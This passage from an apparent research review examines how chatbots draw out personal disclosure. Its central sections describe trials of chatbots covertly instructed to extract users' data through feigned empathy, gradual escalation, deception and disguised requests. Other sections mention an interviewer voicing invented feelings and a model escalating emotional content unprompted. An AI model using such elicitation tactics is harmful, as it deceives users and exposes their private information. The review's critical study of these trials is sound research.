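People return favours as well as disclosures, and a company can use this to get contact details. In *From web forms to chatbots*, Adam and Benlian ran a randomised field experiment with 386 users of an online decision aid, a tool that helps people choose a product by asking about their preferences. They varied whether the tool presented its requests as a conversation and whether it gave users information likely to make them want to return the favour. Each feature made users more likely to give their email address, and the two also had a joint effect. A follow-up experiment with 182 people supported these results. The features seemed to work partly by making the exchange feel more social and by changing how much people worried about privacy. An email address is a shallow disclosure, so the finding may not extend to secrets.

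The largest test of question order is *Disclosure decisions*, by Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues. They used an online questionnaire to put 18 questions to 1,276 people in the United Kingdom on behalf of a fictional data company. The questions covered topics from shopping to illness, drug use and sex, and people could decline to answer any of them. The researchers varied the order of the questions, what they told people about how many others had answered, and the sentence before each question.

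| What varied | Version | Share of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Mild questions first | 93.9% |
| | Random | 91.4% |
| | Invasive questions first | 89.8% |
| What others did | Most had answered | 94.0% |
| | No information | 91.8% |
| | Most had declined | 89.4% |
| Sentence before each question | The reason for the question | 93.3% |
| | None | 92.0% |
| | An unrelated fact about the company | 90.9% |

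When mild questions came first, people answered only about 0.7 more questions out of 18 than in the opposite order. Claims about what other people had done made slightly more difference than the order. Themistocleous and colleagues also report that, when the company gave its reasons, the mild-first order did significantly better than the invasive-first one (p = .006), but their test statistic for that comparison corresponds to a p-value of about .11, which is not significant.

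The unrelated facts resemble Moon's. Stating that the company operates in 17 countries did not increase disclosure, which counts against the idea that people disclose more in return for any information at all. However, that statement is less personal than one about a computer's unused potential, and it is unrelated to the question. Giving a reason increased disclosure slightly, but a reason could reassure people without making them feel obliged to reciprocate.

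In 2012 Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues had found the opposite effect, with people disclosing more when the most intrusive questions came first, perhaps because the later ones felt mild by comparison. The two studies may have measured different things. Themistocleous and colleagues counted any answer as disclosure, so someone who falsely denied taking drugs scored the same as someone who admitted it. Acquisti and colleagues looked at whether people admitted to sensitive behaviour. A gentle start could make people less likely to refuse a question without making them more honest.

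Neither questionnaire could adapt to the answers, as a chatbot can. The woman with insomnia went from her sleep to her thoughts and then to her marriage, and each question built on what she had just said. In a fixed list, even a well-ordered one, a question about her marriage would not have built on her previous answers. The small effect in the questionnaire may therefore underestimate the effect of escalation in conversation.

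### Closeness to human and AI partners

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues adapted the fast friends procedure to compare human and AI partners. They analysed data from 492 university students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. Each participant typed answers to eight questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. The questions were either small talk or "deep talk", which covered topics such as a most treasured memory or what one values in a friendship.

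Half of the partners' answers came from six people who had answered the questions earlier in a laboratory, and the other half came from PaLM 2, an older Google model. The researchers gave PaLM 2 a one-sentence instruction to invent six students and answer for them, without specifying how open or emotional the answers should be. Both kinds of partner had the same names, ages, home towns and fields of study. No partner was present during the exchange, but random pauses of a few seconds made it seem live.

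Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. In the first study, everyone believed the partner was human. In the second, which covered only deep talk, the researchers told another group that the partner was an AI, which was false for about half of that group. The table below shows the average ratings. The figures in the last row are approximate because they come from the paper's averages for larger groups.

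| Questions | What participants believed | Human answers | AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small talk | Partner is human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Partner is human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk | Partner is an AI | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |

In deep talk with a supposed human, participants felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people (p = .028). In small talk they felt closer to the real people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deep talk produced no more closeness than small talk overall, and somewhat less with the real people's answers. This result fits poorly with the theory behind the fast friends procedure, that intimate questions bring people together.

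To explain the AI's advantage, Kleinert and colleagues used software that measures self-disclosure as the share of words that refer to oneself, to emotions or to social life. This share was 38.0% in the AI's deep-talk answers and 32.3% in the humans', although the answers were about equally long. When a partner's answers had a higher share, participants felt closer to that partner (a correlation of 0.24) and their own answers had a higher share too (0.18). The researchers therefore propose reciprocity as the explanation: the AI's characters opened up more, and participants felt closer and opened up in return. They add that people hold back on emotional topics because a listener might react badly or misuse the information, whereas an AI runs no such risk.

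This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The word counts were exploratory and compared only six AI characters with six people. If the AI's answers were also warmer or better written, participants would have felt closer to the same partners, and the correlation with disclosure would look the same. The word count also measures subject matter more than depth, since a cheerful sentence about seeing friends would score highly. Participants' own share of disclosing words rose only from 33.3% to 34.8% (p = .049), or about three of the roughly 200 words each person wrote. The paper's discussion links participants' own disclosure to closeness, but that correlation was not significant in the results.

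The AI label reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 on average. Participants read the same answers under either label, so the difference must come from what they believed. Those who thought they were writing to an AI wrote about 8% less (182 words instead of 198), and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the label reduced people's motivation to engage, though people might equally have written less because they felt less close. The label did not change the share of disclosing words, so participants told an AI less in total but were no more guarded in what they wrote.

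Closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange when people believed the partner was an AI. The paper's title says AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that claim, but the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = .155).

In the 2014 virtual-human study, by contrast, people were less afraid of being judged when they believed they were talking to software. The two findings are compatible, because a student who tells a machine a treasured memory avoids little embarrassment and loses the chance to make a friend, while someone with a shameful secret may care more about avoiding embarrassment.

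Because the answers were fixed, a partner could not ask a follow-up question, remember an earlier answer or show that it had understood. Such responsiveness is central to intimacy in Laurenceau and colleagues' model. Today's chatbots do all of this and write far better than PaLM 2, so they might draw out more disclosure. They might also make mistakes that remind people they are talking to a machine, which a prepared text avoids. Unlike the partner in this experiment, a commercial chatbot doesn't normally present itself as a 25-year-old student.

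### Whether an invented past is deception

Some students in the closeness experiment read the memories of invented people they believed were real. This was deception by any ordinary definition, and the researchers told them the truth after the study ended. It's harder to say whether an invented past is deception when the user knows that the partner is software.

One defence of giving an AI system an invented past is that people can enjoy a story without believing it, so users could treat that past as fiction, as they would a character's in a novel. Kang and Gratch describe a 2009 experiment by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues in which a virtual exercise counsellor told stories from a human life. Users enjoyed talking to it more when it presented the stories as its own than when it attributed them to someone else.

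But a reader doesn't normally owe a character anything, whereas reciprocity works by creating a feeling of obligation. When a stranger confides in someone, the stranger takes a risk, and it seems fair to take one in return. A chatbot's invented divorce costs it nothing, while the user's answer is true and may stay on a company's servers. Knowing that the partner is a machine doesn't reliably prevent the response, as the closeness to partners labelled as AI suggests. The designers of the life-story chatbot themselves warn that, in fields such as mental health or trauma, feigned shared experience could lead people to trust a chatbot too much or put off getting professional help. Their own trial covered only career worries, where they expected less risk of harm. (The malicious chatbot that Zhan and colleagues built also used empathy and shared stories.)

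Kang and Gratch tried to avoid the problem by giving their interviewer a machine's history instead of a human one. Much of that history was true, such as where engineers had built the interviewer. But the interviewer also said it felt furious when people treated it as a machine without thoughts or feelings, so a system can present itself as a machine and still claim false feelings. Before the question about sex, it mentioned a man who had recently come in and told it his most intimate problems. That remark might have made a careful listener wonder whether it would repeat their answers to the next visitor.

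Reciprocity can draw out at least some disclosures without the system making anything up about itself. Moon's computer shared only facts about its hardware, and Adam and Benlian's decision aid got email addresses in return for information. It is less clear whether honest methods draw out deep disclosures as well as an invented life does, because the experiments with life stories changed both the content of the chatbot's messages and the claim that it had lived through them. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot tell the same story about someone else, as Bickmore's counsellor did, and measuring how deeply people disclose in return.

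However, banning chatbots from inventing a past might make little difference to how much people disclose. In the trial about work worries, users of the chatbot that had no life story and made no remarks about itself still made deep disclosures in 38% of their replies.

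## Trials of chatbots instructed to extract personal information

Researchers designed most of the machines in those experiments to seem likeable or to help with a study. A dishonest operator would instead want to collect facts about users without alarming them. Anyone who builds a chatbot on a company's language model can write its system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. Two teams have run randomised trials to measure how much personal information a chatbot can extract when its system prompt instructs it to do so. The models' built-in safeguards did not prevent this use in either trial.

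### Twelve chatbots and a form

Zhan and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and told them only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Each person talked in English, on any topic, to one of twelve chatbots, then filled in a questionnaire and learned the study's real purpose. The session took about 20 minutes and paid $4. The researchers excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished, mostly for failing attention checks or barely talking to the chatbot. That left 502, or about 42 for each chatbot.

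The twelve chatbots combined three models with four sets of instructions. The models were a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 and a small model from Mistral. The benign chatbots had ordinary instructions. The direct ones asked openly for personal information at every turn, and the "user-benefit" ones dealt with the person's request before asking. The reciprocal ones did the same and also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

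Zhan and colleagues used NuExtract, a language model trained to extract facts from text, to count what people disclosed. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. One of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand, and agreement with the software was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older privacy tool scored 0.32.

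All three kinds of malicious chatbot collected more personal information than the benign ones, though much of this gap may be because the benign chatbots rarely asked for any. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often.

The researchers therefore showed a form to 50 other people before a promised conversation with a chatbot, and told them that any details they gave would make the conversation more personal. Only 12 (24%) gave any. Three completed every field, all with false information, and a fourth also gave false details. By contrast, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the large Llama model with user-benefit instructions, as did 40 of 43 with reciprocal instructions. The paper's claim that over 90% of people disclosed to malicious chatbots is based on these two groups, which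 Zhan and colleagues chose for the comparison because their chatbots had collected the most information.

The form was also easy to refuse. It had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas people could ignore a chatbot's question only in the middle of a conversation. The paper also contrasts the 6% of people who completed the whole form with the more than 80% who responded to the chatbots' requests, but the second figure is the average share of questions answered, not a share of people. In the experiment by Themistocleous and colleagues, where the questionnaire was the whole task, people answered about nine in ten questions. The 24% therefore mostly shows how few people fill in an optional form.

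The content of the answers is better evidence that conversation matters. Only three people used the form's box for anything else they wanted to share, and one of them wrote "I like country music". In the two chatbot groups, more than 90% of people disclosed something beyond the form's fixed fields, such as whom they lived with, details about their family or a health problem. One person wanted advice about a honeymoon, and the chatbot asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and that their own mother still opposed the marriage. A form could hardly have included that question, because nobody would have known to ask it. The answer also disclosed something about the mother, who had not agreed to take part.

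### More facts or truer ones

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts of personal information, and both collected significantly more than the reciprocal ones (p < .001). The paper's abstract calls the social strategies "the most effective", and some readers wrongly took this to mean that they collected the most. Desmarais (2025), in *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, reported for Euronews that chatbots using empathy or emotional support extracted the most information.

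The direct and user-benefit chatbots may have done equally well because they behaved alike. In 54.1% of their conversations, the direct chatbots dealt with the person's request before asking for data, although nobody had instructed them to.

People were more truthful with the reciprocal chatbots. Zhan and colleagues randomly sampled 70 people who admitted giving false data and 70 who said their data was real, then compared what they had told the chatbot with their Prolific records, which include age, gender and country. Only 61 had mentioned something that the researchers could check. Among them, 40 of the 41 who admitted lying had lied, and 17 of the 20 who claimed to be truthful had told the truth. The table below shows which chatbots the 40 confirmed liars had talked to.

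| Chatbot | Information collected | Confirmed liars | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Least | 3 (7.5%) | Level with reciprocal |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 (40%) | Below benign and reciprocal |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 (42.5%) | Below benign |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | 4 (10%) | Level with benign |

These percentages are shares of the 40 people who lied, not the chance that a person lied to each kind of chatbot. The benign chatbots' figure is low partly because people told them little and so had fewer chances to lie. That explanation works less well for the reciprocal chatbots, which collected a good deal. The questionnaire answers from all participants agree with the check. People who talked to direct or user-benefit chatbots were significantly more likely to report giving false or incomplete data.

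Which strategy is more effective therefore depends on what the operator wants. Someone planning to impersonate a victim needs the correct date of birth, and having more details is less useful if many are false and the operator can't tell which. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many true details each strategy obtained, so the direct chatbots may have collected more of those too.

The trial also can't show which part of the reciprocal instructions made people more honest, because the instructions combined sympathy, stories and a promise of confidentiality. Some participants found the stories artificial, but none complained about the supportive manner, so reciprocity itself may not have been the main cause.

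### The "12.5 times" figure

The best-known claim from this trial, that malicious chatbots can lead people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" of their personal information, comes from King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which doesn't explain the calculation. The number isn't in the text of the paper or in Zhan and colleagues' conference slides. It is also missing from *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), a release from UPV, the Spanish university that took part, and from the research group's own summary, HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*.

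The paper presents the amounts collected only as a box plot, with no averages in the text. Someone may have divided one of the plotted values by another, and "up to" suggests that 12.5 was the largest of several ratios. When the benign chatbots collected almost nothing, a small change in their amount can greatly change the ratio. For example, six items are twelve times half an item but only six times one item. Without a derivation, the 12.5 figure can't be used to measure how much a malicious chatbot adds.

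### Seeking one kind of information

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could obtain a kind of information that its operator had chosen in advance. Other details that people disclose, such as their age and hobbies, may not be useful to the operator. In November 2024 the researchers recruited 84 people in China through posters in WeChat groups. Participants were mostly university students, and their average age was 24. Each had nine conversations in Chinese about study, work and everyday life, which took about 50 minutes in total, and received 90 yuan.

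The chatbot sought one of six classes of information, such as financial or medical details, in the targeted version and any personal information in the untargeted version. The researchers used four types of strategy: moving gradually towards sensitive topics, prompting people to correct a wrong assumption, appealing to what others do, and deception. Four chatbots each used one strategy throughout, a fifth chose at random, and a sixth, adaptive chatbot chose by estimating how willing and able the person was to disclose. All six rewrote their replies to seem less intrusive.

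A seventh chatbot, the baseline, used none of the four strategies, but it had the same hidden aim as the others and also rewrote its replies. The trial therefore measures what the strategies added to a chatbot that was already collecting information covertly. It did not include an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues report that the strategies increased targeted disclosure by 205.4%. Chatbots with a strategy obtained at least one item of the kind they sought in 61.7% of conversations, and the baseline did so in 20.2%. The increase is relative to the baseline:

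61.7 / 20.2 − 1 = 2.054, or 205.4%

In absolute terms, the strategies succeeded in about 41 more conversations out of every hundred. The adaptive chatbot had the highest success rate, 73.3%, but the paper compares it with a baseline of 32.7%:

73.3 / 32.7 − 1 = 1.242, or 124.2%

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the baseline has two values. The success rates of the six individual strategies, which the paper also compares with 32.7%, average 57.1%, not 61.7%, so the two sets of figures probably average over different things. An average of 57.1% is only 75% higher than 32.7%. The strategies outperform the baseline under either calculation, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which baseline is right.

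Two other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The chatbot that appealed to what others do reportedly obtained at least one targeted item in 53.5% of conversations, but averaged 0.31 targeted items per conversation. If both figures covered the same conversations, the average would have to be at least 0.535.

The effect was smaller in the untargeted version. Chatbots using the strategies obtained some personal information in 85.9% of conversations, compared with 53.5% for the baseline, a relative increase of 60.6%. The number of items per conversation rose by only about 31%, from 1.73 to 2.26.

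Success also varied by the type of information:

| Type of information | Obtained when the chatbot sought it | Obtained in the untargeted version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Authenticating, such as identity numbers | 44% | 0% |

Targeting made little difference to lifestyle information, which people gave in most conversations anyway. It mattered most for information people rarely volunteered. No one gave authenticating information in the untargeted version, but the chatbots obtained it in 44% of the conversations in which they sought it. One student who wanted help with exam revision gave a phone number to receive reminders from a service that did not exist. Another participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade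 it, and the chatbot went back to the task. A firm rule that someone already follows may protect them better than a judgement made during the conversation, though one case can't establish this.

Chatbots also obtained more targeted items in conversations about study (0.89 per conversation) and work (0.76) than in those about everyday life (0.54). Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work offer more natural openings for questions about money or achievements.

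The trial's groups were very small. Two versions and seven chatbots make 14 groups, so if the groups were equal in size, the adaptive chatbot's 73.3% comes from about six people who had nine conversations each. Individuals differed greatly in how much they disclosed, so one very talkative participant could shift a group's result. The statistical test comparing the strategies has 244 degrees of freedom for error, far more than the number of participants. It therefore seems to treat several observations from one person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

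### Comparing the two trials

The trials agree that instructions can make a chatbot obtain more personal information, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Zhan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 502, average age 37, mostly in the UK, the rest of Europe and the US | 84, average age 24, in China |
| Language | English | Chinese |
| Conversations per person | One | Nine |
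| Comparison chatbot | Ordinary instructions | Hidden aim but no strategy |
| How they counted items | Software, with 103 categories | Researchers reading the conversations, with six classes |
| Check for false answers | Prolific records, for a sample | None |
| Effect of the model | The largest collected most | No significant difference |

The disagreement about model size is smaller than it looks. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, each model wrote its own replies. The large Llama model collected significantly more personal data than the two small models, partly because it asked several personal questions at once. One participant complained, "Most people just ask one question at a time". The small Mistral model asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges, then drifted from its instructions and just answered people's questions. The large model was also better at conversation.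 When a participant joked about dancing with squirrels, it joined in, offered facts about squirrels and asked who else lived there.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a large and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, but only on planning tasks, such as estimating the person's willingness to disclose and choosing a strategy. GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants read. Average disclosure in the targeted version was between 3.06 and 3.38 items per conversation, whichever model did the planning. This suggests that a small model can plan such a conversation well enough. The experiment didn't test whether a small model can also write the replies, so it doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that small, freely available models are sufficient.

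The trials differ more seriously in how they handled false answers. To protect participants' anonymity, Zhang and colleagues counted what they disclosed without checking whether it was true. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. There is some reason to believe such statements, because in the larger trial, 57 of the 61 people whose answers the researchers could check had reported honestly whether they lied. But those people answered an online questionnaire, and it may be harder to admit making things up to researchers at a debriefing.

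The number of items per conversation also can't be compared across the trials. One team might count a remark about a job and a home town as two items, while the other might count it as one or three, depending on how finely it divided its six classes. Zhan and colleagues say they used their software to compare groups, not to establish absolute numbers, and it is safer to use both sets of counts that way.

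### How much people tell and how risky it feels

People who talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots felt that the chatbots asked for too much and that their questions were less relevant and less justified than those of the other chatbots. They also rated the risk to their privacy as higher, yet these chatbots collected the most personal information. Zhan and colleagues connect this with the "privacy paradox", the finding that people who worry about privacy often disclose a lot anyway.

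This behaviour may be less contradictory than it seems. There is little risk in sharing one's age or country, so a person could reasonably answer the questions despite disliking them. Others protected themselves by lying. Because the questionnaire came after the conversation, some people may have thought about the risk only when a researcher raised it.

The reciprocal chatbots collected far more personal information than the benign chatbots, but participants trusted them about as much and found their requests about as relevant and justified. This may be partly because the reciprocal chatbots collected less than the other malicious ones, which gave people less to object to. But when the researchers coded how often each chatbot asked for personal data, they found no significant difference among the three malicious kinds. That makes it more likely that people were responding to how the chatbots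 asked.

Comparing the models avoids part of this problem. The large Llama model collected more personal information than the small models, and people thought it asked for too much, but they did not rate the risk to their privacy as significantly higher. Their annoyance at being asked so many questions evidently didn't make them worry more about where their answers might go.

José Such, one of the researchers, goes further in UPV's release, saying that people notice something strange about some strategies but not about the social ones. The questionnaire covered trust, risk and the relevance of the questions, but did not directly test whether people suspected a hidden purpose. Its results are equally consistent with people not noticing and with people noticing but not minding. One participant knew that the chatbot was asking for personal information and found this acceptable because the chatbot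 was polite and the questions weren't too sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that their participants failed to detect the manipulation and found the manipulative chatbots more trustworthy. In the untargeted version, participants did rate the adaptive chatbot significantly higher than the baseline for trust, usability and satisfaction. But in the targeted version, which produced the 205.4% figure, ratings of trust (p = .15) and satisfaction (p = .30) did not differ significantly among the chatbots. With about six people in each group, this is weak evidence that people liked them equally. The baseline chatbot also collected information covertly, so the ratings can't show how either would compare with an honest chatbot.

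The participants' comments explain the gap better than the ratings do. One believed the chatbot's questions were "prompting them to provide more information" so it could help more. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. A question that would look intrusive on its own can seem like part of the service when it comes with good advice. Often it is, since a chatbot helping with a budget needs to know about income. People can't easily tell which answers the task requires and which serve only the operator.

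Users' unease is therefore an unreliable warning sign. A company that looked for malicious chatbots through complaints or low ratings would probably first find those that ask bluntly, although people also give them more false answers. A sympathetic chatbot that collects fewer but more accurate details could keep good ratings for much longer, so a regular test for elicitation would have to measure what people disclose separately from how they feel about it.

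### Shallow facts, paid participants and old models

Neither trial graded how intimate the disclosures were. On the five-level scale from Kwok and colleagues, most of them would fall at D1 or D2, which cover plain facts and tastes. The story about the mother who opposed a marriage would be D3, but Zhan and colleagues don't report how common such stories were. They also did not publish the conversations, because details such as a sequence of jobs could identify someone even with names removed, so other researchers can't grade the depth themselves. Disclosing some of the shallow facts, such as identity numbers, could still do a good deal of harm.

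Paying participants could have raised or lowered the counts. They may have answered questions because they saw this as part of the job, and they may have trusted a university with details they would keep from an unknown company. But people told Zhan and colleagues that they would be about as willing to give ChatGPT the same information. Many also lied to the chatbot about facts that Prolific already held, which suggests that they didn't treat it as just another part of the survey.

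All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Before their trial, Zhan and colleagues gave the same invented messages to GPT-4o and to the open models, and the models they went on to use gave replies similar to GPT-4o's. But no participant talked to GPT-4o, and similar replies to prepared messages don't guarantee similar results over a whole conversation. Current models converse much better and follow long instructions more reliably, which would help a malicious operator, but they may also refuse such instructions more often, so the net effect is unknown.

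No replication with a 2026 model seems to have appeared. The closest recent trials study chatbots with hidden aims, but they measure what people believe rather than what they disclose. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked for everyday advice from a chatbot that either supported their wellbeing or subtly steered them towards something that benefited its owner. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether warnings attached to a chatbot's manipulative messages change how people respond. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as its main model, on the grounds that GPT-4o has a distinctive social style and results from it may not generalise. The same doubt applies to the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o wrote everything the chatbot said and participants found the chatbot warm, polite and hard to refuse.

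## Trials that follow people over days and weeks

Most of the trials described so far lasted a single session. People who use a chatbot every day may come to tell it either more or less than they did in the first hour.

A single session can overstate how much people disclose because the system is new to them. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* that research on robots and software agents has found that novelty fades over repeated meetings. Someone who confides in a chatbot out of curiosity may not do it again. A single session can also understate disclosure, because people may hold back until they know how the chatbot responds. And a chatbot with memory can draw on more after each conversation. If the woman with insomnia came back a week later, it could ask how things were with her husband.

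Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot app, which Marita Skjuve and colleagues published in 2022. They found that continued use could make people feel close to the chatbot and emotionally safe with it. But relationships grew closer or more distant depending on the benefits and drawbacks users perceived, much as social penetration theory predicts. The participants had chosen to use a companion app, so the study can't show whether time, the app's design or their own needs made them open up.

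### Five days of advice about relationships

To test how different chatbots affect disclosure over time, researchers have to assign people to them at random and have them return for repeated conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with 992 people, who each had five 15-to-20-minute conversations with a chatbot on consecutive days. The topics began with what makes a healthy relationship and how people show affection, moved on to someone who drains the participant's energy and a time when someone hurt them, and ended with a difficult conversation they needed to have. All the chatbots had instructions to let the participant lead and to avoid asking a question in every turn.

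Before the trial, participants completed a survey about their income, health, politics, values and recent events such as a divorce or a lost job. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. The first had no personal information and started afresh each day. The second received a summary of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of their survey answers.

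In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of the conversation without being asked, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. The main trial therefore tested a deliberately restrained chatbot, and an uncorrected one might have drawn out more disclosure. The pilot also suggests that a model can have some tendency to intensify personal conversations by default, though Akbulut and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

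To measure disclosure, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, split what participants wrote into single statements. It counted those that expressed the writer's feelings, opinions or experiences, or gave facts about them. The count rose from day to day with all three chatbots. It averaged 3.04 without personalisation and 3.34 with memory, and it rose by 0.156 a day without personalisation and by 0.252 a day with memory. Since the averages apply to the middle day, these slopes imply roughly the following counts:

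| Chatbot | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 2.73 | 3.04 | 3.35 | 0.62 |
| Memory of past conversations | 2.84 | 3.34 | 3.84 | 1.01 |

The rise without memory was about three-fifths as large as the rise with it. The difference between the two average counts fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .052). The difference between the slopes was significant (p = .011), but that analysis was exploratory and had no correction for multiple comparisons. The average count for the chatbot that had the survey answers did not differ significantly from that of either of the others.

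Akbulut and colleagues describe their counts as rates per conversation. Three statements seems very few for a 15-minute conversation about relationships, so the figures may be averages per message. The comparison between chatbots would hold either way.

These two chatbots differed in their instructions as well as in memory. The personalised ones had long instructions on how to tailor their replies and match the user's tone. The published instructions against escalating emotion appear only in the personalised version, although the researchers write that they changed them for every group. These differences had their own effect, since people were already less willing to act on the memory chatbot's advice on the first day, when it had nothing to remember, than on advice from the chatbot without personalisation. The gap in disclosure is harder to explain this way, because the instructions stayed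 the same all week while the gap grew from about 0.1 to 0.5.

### Counted and self-reported disclosure

After each conversation, participants also rated how much they agreed that it had been "intimate or deep". These ratings rose by 0.11 points a day on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. At the end of the week, participants rated how much they had discussed things like their deepest feelings and what they felt guilty about, and again the groups did not differ. So people may have disclosed more to the chatbot with memory without feeling that they had been more intimate with it.

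One explanation is that participants didn't notice how much they were disclosing. Once someone has told a chatbot about a difficult sister, the next detail can seem like a small addition. If this explanation is right, users' own reports will miss some of what they disclosed, and users can't meaningfully consent to disclosures they haven't noticed.

But both measures could also be accurate, because they measure different things. The count treats every statement equally, so "that movie is terrible" counts as much as admitting to an affair. Opinions were the most common type of disclosure, and most of the extra disclosures with memory were opinions or personal experiences. Someone who offers a few more opinions has no reason to rate the conversation as more intimate. In the terms used earlier, the count is closer to breadth and the ratings are closer to depth.

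The disagreement between the measures may also be smaller than it looks. Self-reported ratings also rose slightly faster with memory, by 0.04 points a day, though this could easily be chance. One significant and one non-significant result in the same direction don't establish that people's perceptions and behaviour diverged.

The count also doesn't separate new information from repetition, which could hide part of memory's effect. If a chatbot doesn't retain yesterday's conversation, a user may have to explain again that her sister borrowed money and never repaid it, and each retelling counts as disclosure. With memory, she can go straight to what happened next. Counting only facts that the user hadn't disclosed before might therefore show a wider gap between chatbots with and without memory.

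The researchers checked the counting model against two human annotators, and its results were about as close to theirs as theirs were to each other, or slightly less close. But the check used only 65 passages, taken from other collections such as counselling conversations and online confessions. A better test would use the trial's own conversations, grade each new disclosure for depth, and collect self-reports separately. Researchers could then tell whether people had disclosed more without realising it or had only said more about ordinary things.

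### What people come to find acceptable

Before and after the trial, participants rated how much they agreed that it is acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. Agreement rose by 0.74 points, more than for seeking friendship (0.47), emotional care (0.45) or advice (0.17) from AI. Personalisation did not significantly affect the change for intimate information. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

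Talking to a chatbot every day may have changed participants' minds, perhaps because nothing bad happened. People also tend to approve of things they have just spent a week doing. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out other causes, such as answering repeated questions about intimacy with AI. The final questionnaire came right after the fifth conversation, so it's unclear whether the change lasted.

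If using chatbots really does make people more willing to accept intimate disclosure to them, that complicates one popular standard for privacy. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. A limit based on users' current norms would then loosen as they used the product.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

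In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI report a longer trial. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or topics of their choice.

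A language model graded both the user's and the chatbot's messages from 1 to 3 for disclosure of information, thoughts and feelings. For information, a user who gave their age and job would score 2, and one who mentioned years of insomnia and several failed medications would score 3.

People disclosed more in text than by voice, perhaps partly because typing is more private than speaking aloud, especially in public. They shared more information and thoughts with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but about the same amount of feeling. The comparison between text and voice is less reliable than the comparison between the two voices, because the researchers gave both voices special instructions but left the text version with its ordinary behaviour.

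In text conversations, users and the chatbot had similar average disclosure scores, while in voice conversations users disclosed less than the chatbot. Fang and colleagues suggest that the user and the chatbot mirrored each other more closely in text. The similar averages are consistent with reciprocity, but they could also arise if the chatbot adapted to whatever the user wrote and its own remarks had no influence on the user.

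Fang and colleagues studied four weeks of conversations, which could have shown whether disclosure grows, levels off or fades as the novelty wears off, but they report disclosure only as an average over the whole period. Time spent with the chatbot barely changed from week to week. However, people had to talk for five minutes a day to stay in the study, and they averaged 5.3 minutes, so their steady use is little evidence of whether they would have kept going unpaid.

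The trial offers some evidence on whether daily personal conversation makes people dependent. Participants given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The regressions behind these findings seem to have the same flaw as the test by Zhang and colleagues, because they treat about 4,900 weekly records from 981 people as independent. When another analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same person, the type of topic made no significant difference to either outcome.

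### Ten conversations with a chatbot that remembers

Sumida and colleagues looked more closely at how memory might lead to disclosure. They had 24 university students talk to InteLLA, a voice agent based on GPT-4o-mini, in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. From the second session on, InteLLA opened by bringing up something from an earlier conversation. After each session, the students rated how comfortable they felt discussing a wide range of topics and deeply personal matters.

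The students' comfort with disclosure rose by 0.08 points a session on a seven-point scale (p = .003), or about 0.7 points over the ten sessions. Their familiarity with the agent, their enjoyment and the quality of the conversation did not reliably increase. In the DeepMind trial, by contrast, closeness and disclosure rose together.

When a student felt more strongly than usual that InteLLA remembered and understood them, they tended to report more comfort with disclosure in the next session (p = .001). In interviews, one student called the agent's memory "a springboard for conversations to expand". Another said that after InteLLA forgot their cat's name, they used it to practise speaking instead of trying to build a relationship with it.

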